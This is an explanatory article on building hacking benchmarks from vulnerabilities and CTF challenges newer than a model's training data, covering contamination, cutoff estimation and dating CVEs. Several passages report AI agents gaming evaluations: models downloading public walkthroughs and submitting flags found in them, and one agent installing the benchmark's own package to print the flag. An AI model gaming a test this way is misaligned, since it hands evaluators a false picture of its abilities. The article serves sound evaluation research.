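# Testing AI hacking ability with vulnerabilities and competitions newer than the model's training data

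## Why the date of a hacking task matters

A post-cutoff hacking test measures how well an AI model can attack software, using only tasks that became public after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Testers exclude older tasks because large language models train on much of the public internet, which includes many hacking problems and their solutions. When a model solves an older problem, testers can't tell from the score whether it worked out the answer or saw it during training.

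### What a hacking test looks like

Most of these tests use an agent, a language model that can run commands, read the output and decide what to try next. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a research post by Hamin and Edelman from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards institute, describes agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools over many turns to solve complex problems. In a hacking test, the agent gets a target (such as a server running flawed software), tools (usually at least a command line) and a goal that a program can check.

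In CVE-Bench, a widely used test, the agent learns of a known flaw in the software on a target server and has to write an exploit for it. To prove that the exploit works, the agent must cause a particular effect, such as creating a certain file or making the server stop responding, and a scoring program keeps checking for that effect. The check is imperfect, since CAISI found that GPT-4o had passed one task without exploiting the flaw, by flooding the server with random data until it stopped responding.

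The software flaws used in such tests mostly come from the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a flaw usually gets there. Someone finds it and tells the software's maker, the maker patches it, and the flaw is then often added to the catalogue so that users know to update and researchers can study it. Publishing this information helps security but makes testing harder. For example, the entry with the identifier CVE-2023-41334 covers a flaw in Astropy, a Python package for astronomers. The security company Tenable's *CVE-2023-41334* page names the faulty function and the argument through which an attacker can insert a command, and it links to the exact code change that fixed the flaw. Not every entry gives this much detail, but a reader who has the fix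 can often work out the attack from it.

Other tests take their tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, or CTFs, in which people solve security puzzles for points. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) lists the usual categories as cryptography, attacks on compiled programs, web security, forensics and reverse engineering. Solving a challenge reveals a secret string, the flag, which players submit as proof. A public tracking site recorded 192 online competitions between January and August 2025. Cybench, a common test of AI models, uses 40 challenges from past competitions. After a competition, players and organisers post write-ups explaining how they solved each challenge, and these sometimes include the flag.

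A leaked flag undermines a test more than a leaked CVE entry does, because a model that has memorized the flag can submit it without doing any hacking. A model that remembers a CVE description still has to turn it into an attack that works on one particular version of the software. *AgentXploit* (2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents, makes this point to defend its scoring.

### Remembering a solution and looking one up

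Contamination is the presence of a test task, its solution or a close description of it in a model's training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the field has no unified definition. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, separate contamination from memorisation. They call a model contaminated if it was trained on identical or similar examples, and say it has memorised them if someone can extract near-exact copies, so a contaminated model may not have retained much.

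Hacking tests are at high risk of leaking into training data. Korda and Evron (2026) argue in *OpenAnt* that the standard public collections of vulnerable code, and many CVE examples that people have reproduced in public, have probably ended up there. They cite an analysis of software engineering tests in which models passed leaked tasks up to 4.9 times as often as unleaked ones. Outsiders can rarely check for leaks directly, because developers of the leading models do not publish their training data. Efforts to prevent leaks are also unreliable. BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, had a marker string in every file so that developers could filter the files out, but some of the material still got into GPT-4's training data, as Roberts and colleagues recount.

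An agent with internet access can look up a task's write-up during the test without having seen it in training. CAISI calls this "solution contamination", distinguishes it from training data contamination, and notes that it can happen even when the task is newer than the model. In CAISI's Cybench logs, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 downloaded public walkthroughs. In one case, GPT-5 searched the text for the flag's format and submitted the match.

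How often this happens depends a great deal on the set-up. Hamin and Edelman estimate that at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs contain successful cases. Lee and colleagues found a much larger effect when they gave an existing hacking agent a web search tool and had it begin each task with a search. Its success rate on NYU CTF Bench, a set of challenges from 2017 to 2023, rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to use existing solutions, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag outright. In one run, it installed the benchmark's own Python package and used it to print the flag. CyberScoop reported in July 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had also seen recent OpenAI and Anthropic models take shortcuts in CTF tests, including internet searches.

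The two problems need different remedies. Testers can limit retrieval by restricting network access. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise for hacking tests, in which the agent can install software packages and visit a short list of approved sites but has no other network access. These restrictions don't remove what the model learned in training, so testers also use tasks newer than its training data.

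### What a date can rule out

A model cannot have memorised text that did not exist when its training data ended. If everything that helps solve a task appeared after that cutoff, a success must come from general skill, looking something up, or luck, rather than from memory of the solution.

A hacking task's date can show that the task was not in the model's training data, but it cannot show that it was. A task that predates the training cutoff may or may not have been included. Even for a newer task, the guarantee is narrow and leaves at least three gaps. In *LiveCodeBench*, a test of programming ability, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) write that testing on later problems ensures that the model has not met the "exact problem" before.

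A vulnerability published after a model's training data ends may still closely resemble hundreds of older ones, because software fails in a limited number of ways. Five of the fifteen vulnerabilities that Fang and colleagues collected involve cross-site scripting, a classic web flaw that lets an attacker plant code that runs in other people's browsers. It is debatable whether this resemblance counts against a test, since human experts also work from patterns they have seen before, and most people would call that skill. It becomes a problem when the new task is nearly a copy of an old one.

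A model may also know a program well without having read about the flaw in it, because flaws often sit in public code for months or years before anyone notices them. *AgentXploit* raises this concern about its own results and reports a partial remedy, an experiment that removes names, comments and file paths from the code but keeps the flaw.

Finally, the dates themselves can be wrong. A model's training data may include material from after its stated cutoff, and a fix for a vulnerability can be public well before the CVE entry appears. Either error can cause a task to be classed as new when its solution was already in the training data.

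### Where the method came from

The idea of splitting tasks by date developed in work on programming puzzles. In March 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, the engineer Horace He tested the model on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and reported that it solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

Roberts and colleagues studied this systematically. They treated the September 2021 cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as a natural experiment, with 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. Lower scores on the newer problems could simply mean that those problems were harder, so the researchers also counted how often each problem appeared on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, and tested whether the models did better on the more widely copied ones. The models did on problems from before the cutoff,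 where each one-unit rise in the logarithm of that count went with a 4.5% rise in the odds that GPT-4's code passed a test case, after adjusting for difficulty. After the cutoff there was no association (an odds ratio of 1.000). On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, the association before the cutoff was much stronger, at 47.8%, and neither model solved any of the seventy-odd newer problems. The study's weakness, which Roberts and colleagues acknowledge, is that some hidden factor could have changed at about the same time.

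Jain and colleagues built date-splitting into their benchmark, LiveCodeBench. It collects problems from programming contests, tags each with its contest date, and scores a model only on those released after the model's training cutoff (or after the model's release, if the developer has not published a cutoff). On problems from the site LeetCode, one DeepSeek model solved about 60% of those from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month of its release. GPT-4o's scores dropped on problems released since November 2023, around its official cutoff. GPT-4 Turbo serves as a control because its cutoff was April 2023, so every problem in the set was new to it. Its scores showed no drastic change from month to month, so a sudden rise in difficulty is unlikely to explain the other models' drops. On problems from another site, AtCoder, scores held fairly steady for all the models, so an early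 date does not by itself mean that a model benefited from contamination.

Fang and colleagues applied the idea to hacking early on. They gathered 15 vulnerabilities in real software, 14 of them from the CVE catalogue, and gave an agent a description of each, along with a browser, a command line and web search. With five attempts at each, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). Nine other models and two standard vulnerability scanners exploited none. According to the dates in the paper, 11 of the vulnerabilities came after GPT-4's training cutoff, and GPT-4 exploited 9 of those (82%).

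This is decent evidence that GPT-4 could do more than recite old exploits, but it is a weak comparison between old and new tasks. The older group has only four tasks, all of which GPT-4 exploited. If two failures fell at random among the 15 tasks, both would be among the newer 11 about half the time. The failures also have ordinary explanations, since one website was hard for the agent to navigate and the detailed description of the other flaw was in Chinese. Web search is a bigger concern, because using newer tasks doesn't help if the agent can look up the exploit. Fang and colleagues also judged success by hand, whereas later tests tend to use an automatic check.

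Fang and colleagues give GPT-4's cutoff as 6 November 2023, but this is probably a release date. Crouse (2023) reported in *OpenAI DevDay* that OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo that day, and the prices Fang and colleagues quote match that model's. OpenAI described GPT-4 Turbo as having knowledge of events up to April 2023. With April 2023 as the cutoff, 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities count as new, and GPT-4 exploited 11 of those 13, or 85%.

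The date given for the Astropy flaw, which is in this set, is wrong in the other direction. The paper uses the date of the flaw's catalogue entry, which MITRE's *astropy vulnerable to RCE in TranformGraph().to_dot_graph function* (2024) confirms as 18 March 2024. But the Linux distribution openSUSE (2023) was already packaging the repaired version on 14 September 2023, with a note describing the change. The fix was public before the paper's own training cutoff but not before April 2023, so the two errors happen to cancel, which a tester cannot count on.

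Researchers still regularly split tests by date, with mixed results. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of agents that weed out false alarms from code scanners, included five projects whose flaws and fixes came 10 to 12 months after the model's cutoff, and its agent still scored 95.5% on F1, a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms. Outside security, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that every model with enough older questions was 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on those than on newer ones. Restricting the test to clean questions also changed the ranking, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models follow online discussions, found no systematic advantage for older material, but its old and new items came from different websites, so they differed in more than age.

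### The decisions a tester has to make

Anyone who builds a post-cutoff hacking test, or has to judge one, faces roughly the same choices in the same order:

1. Which cutoff to use for the model: the date its developer states, or a later one if the model turns out to know about later events.
2. Which date to give each task. The safe choice is the first day on which anything that helps solve it was public.
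3. Where to get the tasks (newly disclosed vulnerabilities, or competitions that are recent or still running), and how much of the internet the agent may reach while it works on them.
4. Whether to run older tasks as well for comparison, and how many of each it takes for a gap in scores to mean anything.
5. How to tell whether a gap comes from contamination or from newer tasks being harder, or just different.
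6. When to replace the tasks, since each new model arrives with a later cutoff and fewer of the old tasks postdate it.

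## Finding out when a model's training data ends

A task counts as new if it was published after the model's training data ends, but testers often don't know exactly when that is. Developers usually give a month, sometimes a vaguer phrase, and sometimes nothing. If testers assume too early a date, the post-cutoff set will include tasks the model may have read about, which inflates the score on that set. If they assume too late a date, they lose some usable tasks or group them with the old ones. The first error is worse, so most of the rules testers use are meant to avoid it, even if that means excluding some usable tasks.

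### Why one model has several end dates

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour through fine-tuning on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Anthropic (2026) describes both stages for its Claude 5.5 models and lists training data that includes public web text, private datasets, user data and text generated by other models. Data from each source can end at a different time, because user feedback can arrive long after the web text was collected, and text from a newer model can contain more recent information.

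Reinforcement learning is probably the biggest worry for hacking tests, because a developer who wants a model to be good at security may build training tasks from recent vulnerabilities or competitions. A few hundred such tasks would barely change what the model knows about current events, but they could overlap with the test.

A stated cutoff may not cover this later material. Models from the same developer often share a cutoff date even though they came out at different times. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Most likely, such models share most of their pretraining data and differ in their later training. If so, the shared date applies to the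 pretraining data and doesn't show when the later training data ends.

A company can also replace a closed model without changing its name, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *MOBILECYBENCH*, a test of attacks on Android apps. Two runs a few months apart may then test models whose training data ends on different dates. Some developers offer pinned snapshots, which stay fixed, and testers should use them where they exist.

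### Why models know little about their last months

Anthropic publishes two dates for its models. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 has reliable knowledge to February 2025 and training data to July 2025.

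The two dates can differ because people keep writing about an event for months or years. A vulnerability published a week before the cutoff might appear in the training data as a single advisory. If it was published two years earlier, people have had time to produce exploit code, blog posts, conference talks and course exercises about it. The model may therefore have learned a lot about the older vulnerability and very little about the newer one, although both predate the cutoff.

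A tester who picks the reliable-knowledge date will therefore treat some possibly seen tasks as new. This seems to have happened in Jang and colleagues' KEX-bench, which tests whether agents can turn known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels into working parts of an attack. They give training cutoffs of February 2025 for Haiku 4.5 and May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic says that it trained these models on data up to July and August 2025, respectively. Using Anthropic's dates makes no difference for Opus 4.6 but cuts the number of post-cutoff CVEs for Haiku 4.5 from three to one, because the other two were public by the end of May 2025. Jang and colleagues report no separate score for new tasks, so the error does not affect their results, but two of the three CVEs behind such a score for Haiku 4.5 would have been in doubt.

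### Estimating a cutoff from the model itself

If the stated date is doubtful, a tester can look for evidence in the model. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, devised a method that needs no access to the training data. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading those before it. Text that resembles the training data tends to have low perplexity. The method works as follows:

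1. Collect texts that carry dates. Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and saved each one as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023. As a second source they took 500 New York Times articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the opening of each text (512 tokens for Wikipedia, 256 for the newspaper).
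3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest. This stops a few odd pages, such as an article that briefly became a redirect, from distorting the result.
4. Rescale the monthly averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, since raw perplexities are not comparable between unrelated models.
5. Take the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff for that source. The low point is often broad, so it is better to read it as a range.

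Cheng and colleagues checked the method on models with open or well-described training data. They searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of that data for copies of the Wikipedia articles and matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J were all trained on a collection called the Pile, and their perplexity was lowest on article versions from around March 2020. The Pile's makers had deliberately included a Wikipedia copy from that date three times.

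Newer models did much worse. RedPajama's training data includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was mid-2019. Most of the discrepancy comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily. A new release contains many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data was from before 2023.

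Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss many. Cheng and colleagues found two copies of an article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their footnote numbers, and ten identical copies of the article on the actor Adam Sandler. Another model, FalconRW, was trained on a dataset that excluded Wikipedia's own site, but it still had an effective cutoff of around January 2020 because the dataset included copies of Wikipedia articles from other sites.

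An effective cutoff in this sense is the date of the version of a source that the model knows best, which may be earlier than the latest text in its training data. RedPajama's effective cutoff was in 2019, but its developers trained it on text from 2022. A tester who used 2019 as the cutoff for a hacking test would fill the post-cutoff set with tasks the model could have seen in training. An estimate like this can therefore justify moving a cutoff later, but not earlier.

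The newspaper test is closer to what someone testing hacking ability needs, because news articles, like vulnerability advisories, mostly appear once and then accumulate. In that test, a rise in perplexity is the useful sign that the training data has ended. For the models with web data ending in 2020, perplexity started to rise early that year, as expected. A tester could try the same test on security advisories grouped by month. The collection need not be huge, since the Wikipedia estimates stayed stable with more than 50 articles per month.

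The main obstacle is that the method needs the probability of every token in a text the tester supplies, which the companies behind the leading closed models generally don't provide. Cheng and colleagues tried it on three models with downloadable weights but undisclosed training data. They estimated an effective cutoff of roughly 2021 for Google's Gemma and much earlier ones for Mistral and LLaMA-2, but called these results speculation because they could not check them.

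With a closed model, a tester can instead switch off the model's internet access and ask it questions, such as which product a recent CVE identifier refers to. Several correct answers about entries from after the stated cutoff are strong evidence that the training data runs later, because such facts are hard to guess. Wrong answers prove little, because the model may fail to recall an advisory that was in its training data.

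### Rules for vague and missing dates

When a developer gives only the month in which a model's training data ends, Jang and colleagues leave CVEs from that month out of both the old and new groups, because nobody outside the company can tell whether they came before or after the cutoff. This removes at most a month of tasks, which is a small loss unless new tasks are already scarce. When the developer gives an exact day, they count a CVE published on that day as old.

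When a model's training cutoff is vague, testers need to leave a wider gap after it. Lee and colleagues, who compared old competition challenges with live ones, could give only "early-2025" as the cutoff for recent versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cautious tester would therefore drop everything dated from January to perhaps April or May 2025. The vague date hardly mattered in their study, because the old challenges ended in 2023 and the new ones came from competitions still in progress.

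For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), Jang and colleagues found no cutoff from the developer and did not classify its tasks by date. This avoids a false claim, but the test cannot show whether Kimi did better on older flaws.

In *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem with GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, and used the date on which they ran the test, July 2026, as an upper limit. Nothing written after a run can have influenced it, so this is the safest date available. But every flaw that was public before the run then counts as possibly seen, so a test made from published CVEs would have no clean tasks left. *MOBILECYBENCH* can use this rule because its agents search current apps for any flaw they can find, and the project found 23 that nobody had publicly reported. For an open-weight model, the date on which the developer posted the weights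 is a better limit. A downloaded file does not change, so that date is just as safe and leaves more tasks.

Zhang and colleagues use an even stricter rule to judge whether an agent has discovered something new. The flaw must not have been public before the run, whatever the model's cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, built a working exploit for a flaw in the file-sharing program ownCloud that had been public for more than two years before the model's cutoff. The researchers count this as real exploit-building but not as a discovery. Their rule also accounts for agents looking up known flaws during the test, and in four successful runs agents looked up the advisory for the ownCloud flaw.

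### What the release date gets right and wrong

Another common substitute is the model's release date. LiveCodeBench falls back on it, and LiveCVEBench, a benchmark made from CVEs, uses it to split its tasks. The date is easy to find, and tasks published after it cannot have been in the model's training data, including its post-training data, unless the company later changes the model.

Splitting tasks by the model's release date puts those that became public between the end of training and the release in the "before" group, even though they are new to the model. This makes contamination harder to detect. Suppose a model solves a share *a* of the tasks from before its real cutoff and a share *b* of those from after it. If a fraction *g* of the "before" group actually falls after the cutoff, the measured difference is (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) instead of *a* − *b*.

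Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives January 2026 for both of the model's cutoffs and 9 June 2026 for its release. If a tester used the release date as the dividing line and drew the "before" tasks evenly from the preceding year, a little over a third of them would postdate the training data. A true difference of 20 percentage points would then appear as about 13, which could easily be mistaken for noise in a small test.

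Choosing too early a date shrinks the difference too, because the "after" group then includes tasks the model saw in training. But it also raises the "after" score, which most readers will take as the model's real ability. A release-date split does not raise that score, so it is a good way to avoid contamination, even though it detects contamination poorly.

### Current cutoffs and release dates

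Anthropic released its recent Claude models three to five calendar months after their stated cutoffs. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, release notes and individual model pages. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 in the overview with Fable 5.2, which has the same cutoff month.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Released | Calendar months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | October 2026 or later | 4 or more |
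| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 5 |

Anthropic lists January 2026 as Fable 5's training-data cutoff and June 2026 as Fable 5.1's. The month it gives for Fable 5.2 and the 5.5 models is probably the reliable-knowledge date, since Anthropic lists that date in a similar comparison of earlier models. Their training data could run somewhat later. Anthropic refers readers to its Transparency Hub for both dates, and a tester should take the training-data date from there.

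Hacking tests published in 2026 recorded these dates for models from other developers:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 31 August 2025 | Jang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | "early-2025" | Lee and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | January 2025 | Jang and colleagues |
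| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | none published | Zhang and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | none documented | Jang and colleagues |

Developers who release a model's weights do not always disclose when its training data ends. For two of the three open-weight models here, the testers had no cutoff date from the developer.

### Which date to use

No single date suits both groups of tasks, so the best approach is to use two and leave out whatever falls between them.

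1. Test a pinned version of the model and record its exact identifier and the date of the run. If the company may have changed the model since its release, only tasks that were still unpublished at the time of the run are safe.
2. Start the "after" group the day after the release or, for an open-weight model, the day after the developer posted the weights. For the Claude models above, this builds in a safety margin of roughly two to four months beyond the end of the cutoff month, and no further margin is needed.
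3. End the "before" group at the earliest cutoff that the developer states, which may be the reliable-knowledge date. Leave out that month if the developer gives no day.
4. If too few tasks postdate the release, start the "after" group from the training-data cutoff instead. Read a month as its last day, skip one more month as a margin, and report this score separately. The extra month is a judgement, not a measured figure, and it cannot rule out later post-training data.
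5. Question the model offline about events after the chosen date. If it knows them, move the date later.

The fallback in step 4 adds many more tasks for some models than for others. For Fable 5.1, it moves the start of the "after" group from 2 September to 1 August 2026, but the extra month or so of tasks is hardly worth the added risk. For Fable 5, it moves the start from 10 June to 1 March, adding more than three months of tasks, which could give a small test enough new vulnerabilities to be worth running.

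## Dating a vulnerability when its fix comes before its announcement

Once a tester has chosen the dividing line for a model, every task needs a date to compare with it. A vulnerability has several dates, which can be months or years apart. Most tests use the date the CVE entry appeared because it is easy to look up, but for open-source software, the fix may have been public long before then.

### What becomes public, and when

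Suppose someone finds a flaw in an open-source program and reports it responsibly. The crawlers that collect web pages for training data then have more and more to find. The usual steps are these, although some can coincide or change places:

1. The finder tells the maintainers in private and gives them time to fix the flaw, commonly 90 days. A crawler finds nothing yet.
2. An organisation with the right to issue CVE numbers reserves one. Until it publishes the entry, the number is an empty placeholder.
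3. The maintainers add a fix to the public code repository. A crawler can now collect the code from before and after the change, a message describing it and sometimes a test that triggers the bug.
4. The project releases a new version. Its release notes may mention the fix, and Linux distributions start to package it.
5. The CVE entry goes public, with a description of the flaw, the affected versions and links, often including one to the fix.
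6. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, adds a severity score, a category of weakness and a list of affected products. These labels make the flaw easier to find but reveal little about how to exploit it.
7. Researchers publish a write-up, a proof of concept or a full exploit. For a test built on this flaw, that is close to an answer key.

The first step is not always private. In *SoK*, a study co-written by NIST researchers, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) report that the Linux kernel's maintainers now ask anyone who finds a bug with a language model to treat it as public. The study also describes a PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks and that attackers tried to exploit before the agreed publication date.

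How much a fix reveals about a vulnerability depends partly on the message published with it. For *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), Pu, Li and colleagues read the messages on the fixes for 100 exploitable Linux kernel flaws. In 79 messages, developers acknowledged a bug that someone could trigger but didn't explain how, and in 8 they gave the steps. In the other 13, they acknowledged no such bug, and in some of these they presented the change as a simplification of the code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, likewise describes security fixes as ordinary improvements when it first publishes them, according to KIberblick's German-language article *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026).

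A fix can help a model trigger a bug even when the fix's message is uninformative. Pu and colleagues' agent, K-REPRO, starts from the fix and tries to trigger the bug. Using the stronger of two models, it succeeded on 6 of the 13 flaws whose fixes had uninformative messages. The code change can also come with a regression test, which checks that the bug has not returned and may show how to trigger it. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) removed such tests from Firefox fixes before giving the fixes to Anthropic's models.

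K-REPRO is given the fix, though. If the same change appeared once in a model's training data, among a huge number of others, the model may have learned nothing useful from it, especially if no text connected the change with an attack. A public fix is therefore weaker evidence of contamination than a public write-up, but it is still enough to undermine a claim that the solution could not have been in the training data.

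The year in a CVE number cannot replace any of these dates. It generally reflects when the issuer reserved the number or when the flaw became public, and the entry can appear in a later year. For example, the entry for the Astropy flaw CVE-2023-41334 appeared in March 2024. A tester should use the publication date in the entry itself, which also lists the reservation date and the date of the last update. The update date is unsuitable because an issuer can correct an old entry years later.

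### How long the steps take

The private stage is long and fairly stable. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of the 14,738 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes vulnerability reports to software makers and gives them 120 days to respond. For fixed flaws, the median time from report to public release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. This delay rarely matters to a tester, because web crawlers cannot collect private reports for training data.

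The delay between a public fix and the release that contains it matters much more. The median delay was 19 days for the 18 Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied. One fix was public 18 days before the release of Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026, so it dates from about 6 February. Mozilla has since moved to weekly updates, but there is still a delay. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, examined six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. At the release of each, Mozilla had already published security fixes that it had not yet shipped.

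The fix for one flaw can also have several release dates. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021), a study of open-source packages, had usable dates for 2,001 security advisories but counted 2,640 advisory-release pairs, because projects often maintain several versions at once and fix each of them. Pu and colleagues note that a Linux kernel fix often takes dozens of days to reach distributions such as Ubuntu, and occasionally more than half a year. A tester who uses the date of a distribution's advisory may therefore date the flaw weeks or months too late.

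The longest delays come from fixes that nobody had recognised as security fixes. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) describes a group of flaws that developers fixed a median of 214 days before anyone reported them as vulnerabilities. Disclosure came a median of 599 days after the fix, and a mean of 756. The study looked for flaws with long delays, so these figures don't represent a typical CVE, but they show that a fix can be public for well over a year before the flaw is disclosed.

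The date of the fix is not always the earliest either, because a flaw is sometimes disclosed first. In six cases in the same study, disclosure came before the fix by a median of 63 days. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019), a study of Android, compared dates for 954 references to patched flaws. For 34 of them, a public repository had disclosed the flaw before developers made their last change to the fix.

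Vulnerabilities in closed-source software are easier to date. Microsoft normally posts its repaired Windows files and a short advisory for each flaw on the same day, the second Tuesday of the month. Researchers can work out the flaw by comparing the old and new files, but only from that day on.

If anyone publishes exploit code, it tends to appear soon after the CVE entry. Lbath and colleagues found a median delay of 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025 and 5 days in 2026. Among flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as under attack within 90 days of the CVE entry, 24% to 30% each year from 2022 to 2026 were listed on or before the day of the entry. For some of these flaws, then, the CVE entry is not the first public sign. Flaws under attack are not typical, but people write about them the most.

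| Interval | Median | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report to public release | 96 to 119 days, depending on the year | 1,417 advisories, 2016 to 2026 | Lbath and colleagues |
| Public fix to Firefox release | 19 days | 18 fixes | Xiao and colleagues |
| Public fix to disclosure, for flaws fixed before anyone reported them | 599 days | A group chosen for long delays | *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* |
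| Disclosure to fix, where disclosure came first | 63 days | 6 flaws | *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* |
| CVE entry to public exploit code | 5 days in 2026 | CVE entries with at least 104 days of follow-up | Lbath and colleagues |

### How many old fixes get into a new test

The damage from these delays depends on how long a period the test covers. Suppose a tester collects CVEs published in the *T* days after a model's cutoff, and that CVEs appear at a steady rate. Let *L* be each CVE's disclosure lag, measured here as the number of days from its public fix to its CVE entry. A CVE published *u* days after the cutoff was fixed before the cutoff if *L* is at least *u*. The expected share of tasks in the "after" group that were fixed before the cutoff is then the average of min(*L*, *T*), divided by *T*.

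If every flaw were fixed 19 days before it was announced, the median lag for Firefox, then a test using flaws announced in the 90 days after the cutoff would have 21% of its supposedly new tasks fixed before the cutoff. Over a full year, the share drops to about 5%. The error is therefore largest in tests made soon after a cutoff, which also have the fewest tasks to spare.

The median lag can be a poor guide to the share of tasks whose fix was public before the cutoff. Suppose nine in ten flaws have no lag and the rest have a lag of 200 days. The median is zero, but 10% of the tasks in a 90-day test would have had a public fix before the cutoff. Shifting all the dates by a typical lag would not correct for this, so a tester has to look up the fix for each task.

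### One flaw on both sides of a cutoff

The Astropy flaw in Fang and colleagues' set shows how the choice of date can move a task from before the model's cutoff to after it. openSUSE was packaging the repaired version by 14 September 2023, and the CVE entry appeared on 18 March 2024. Fang and colleagues used a GPT-4 cutoff between those dates, 6 November 2023, which is probably too late.

The flaw was published 133 days after the model's training data ended, so it counts as new to the model if dated by publication. It counts as old if dated by its fix, which existed at least 53 days before the training data ended. The fix is probably older than that, because Astropy's developers must have made the change before openSUSE could package it. The two dates conflict in the same way for any model whose training data ended in the 186 days between September and March.

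By November 2023, a crawler could have collected the repaired code and openSUSE's note on the change, but not the CVE entry, which explains how the flaw lets an attacker run commands. Any advantage to GPT-4 was therefore probably small. Fang and colleagues count this flaw among GPT-4's 9 successes on 11 new tasks. Moving it to the older group leaves 8 successes on 10 tasks, which lowers the success rate only slightly, from 82% to 80%. The other ten tasks would need the same date check before anyone could call them new.

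### The dates that existing tests use

Fang and colleagues dated their tasks by CVE publication, as did Jang and colleagues for their test on Linux and Windows kernel flaws. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the same in *CheckerBench*, where agents write tools that detect known flaws. They compared the publication dates with each model's release date and found that only 3 of their 300 tasks were newer than Claude Opus 4.8. They warn that code or fixes for these tasks may have appeared earlier.

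The CVE publication date is useful because a program can read this single date for every entry, and it works for closed-source software. If vulnerabilities are sorted by whether they came before or after the model's release, the time between the end of training and the release also covers some of the disclosure lag. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, 129 days after the end of its cutoff month, January. A CVE published after that release could have a fix from January or earlier only if the lag was more than 129 days. The lag for a typical Firefox fix is shorter than that, but the lag for the Astropy fix was longer.

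Pu and colleagues instead used the date developers submitted the fix. Of their 100 kernel flaws, 58 had fixes submitted before the model's cutoff of 30 September 2024 and 42 had fixes submitted after it. Success rates for the two groups did not differ significantly. Using the fix date is a much safer way to choose new tasks because it counts a flaw as old as soon as a fix exists.

Dating a flaw by its fix works less well for old tasks. Pu and colleagues chose their flaws from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for working kernel exploits, and they worried that models might have memorised its write-ups and exploit code. The programme publishes these only after a grace period, so a flaw that developers fixed in August 2024 would count as old even if its write-up appeared after the model's training data ended. The "before" group can therefore include tasks whose exploits the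 model had no chance to memorise, which makes any effect of memorisation harder to see.

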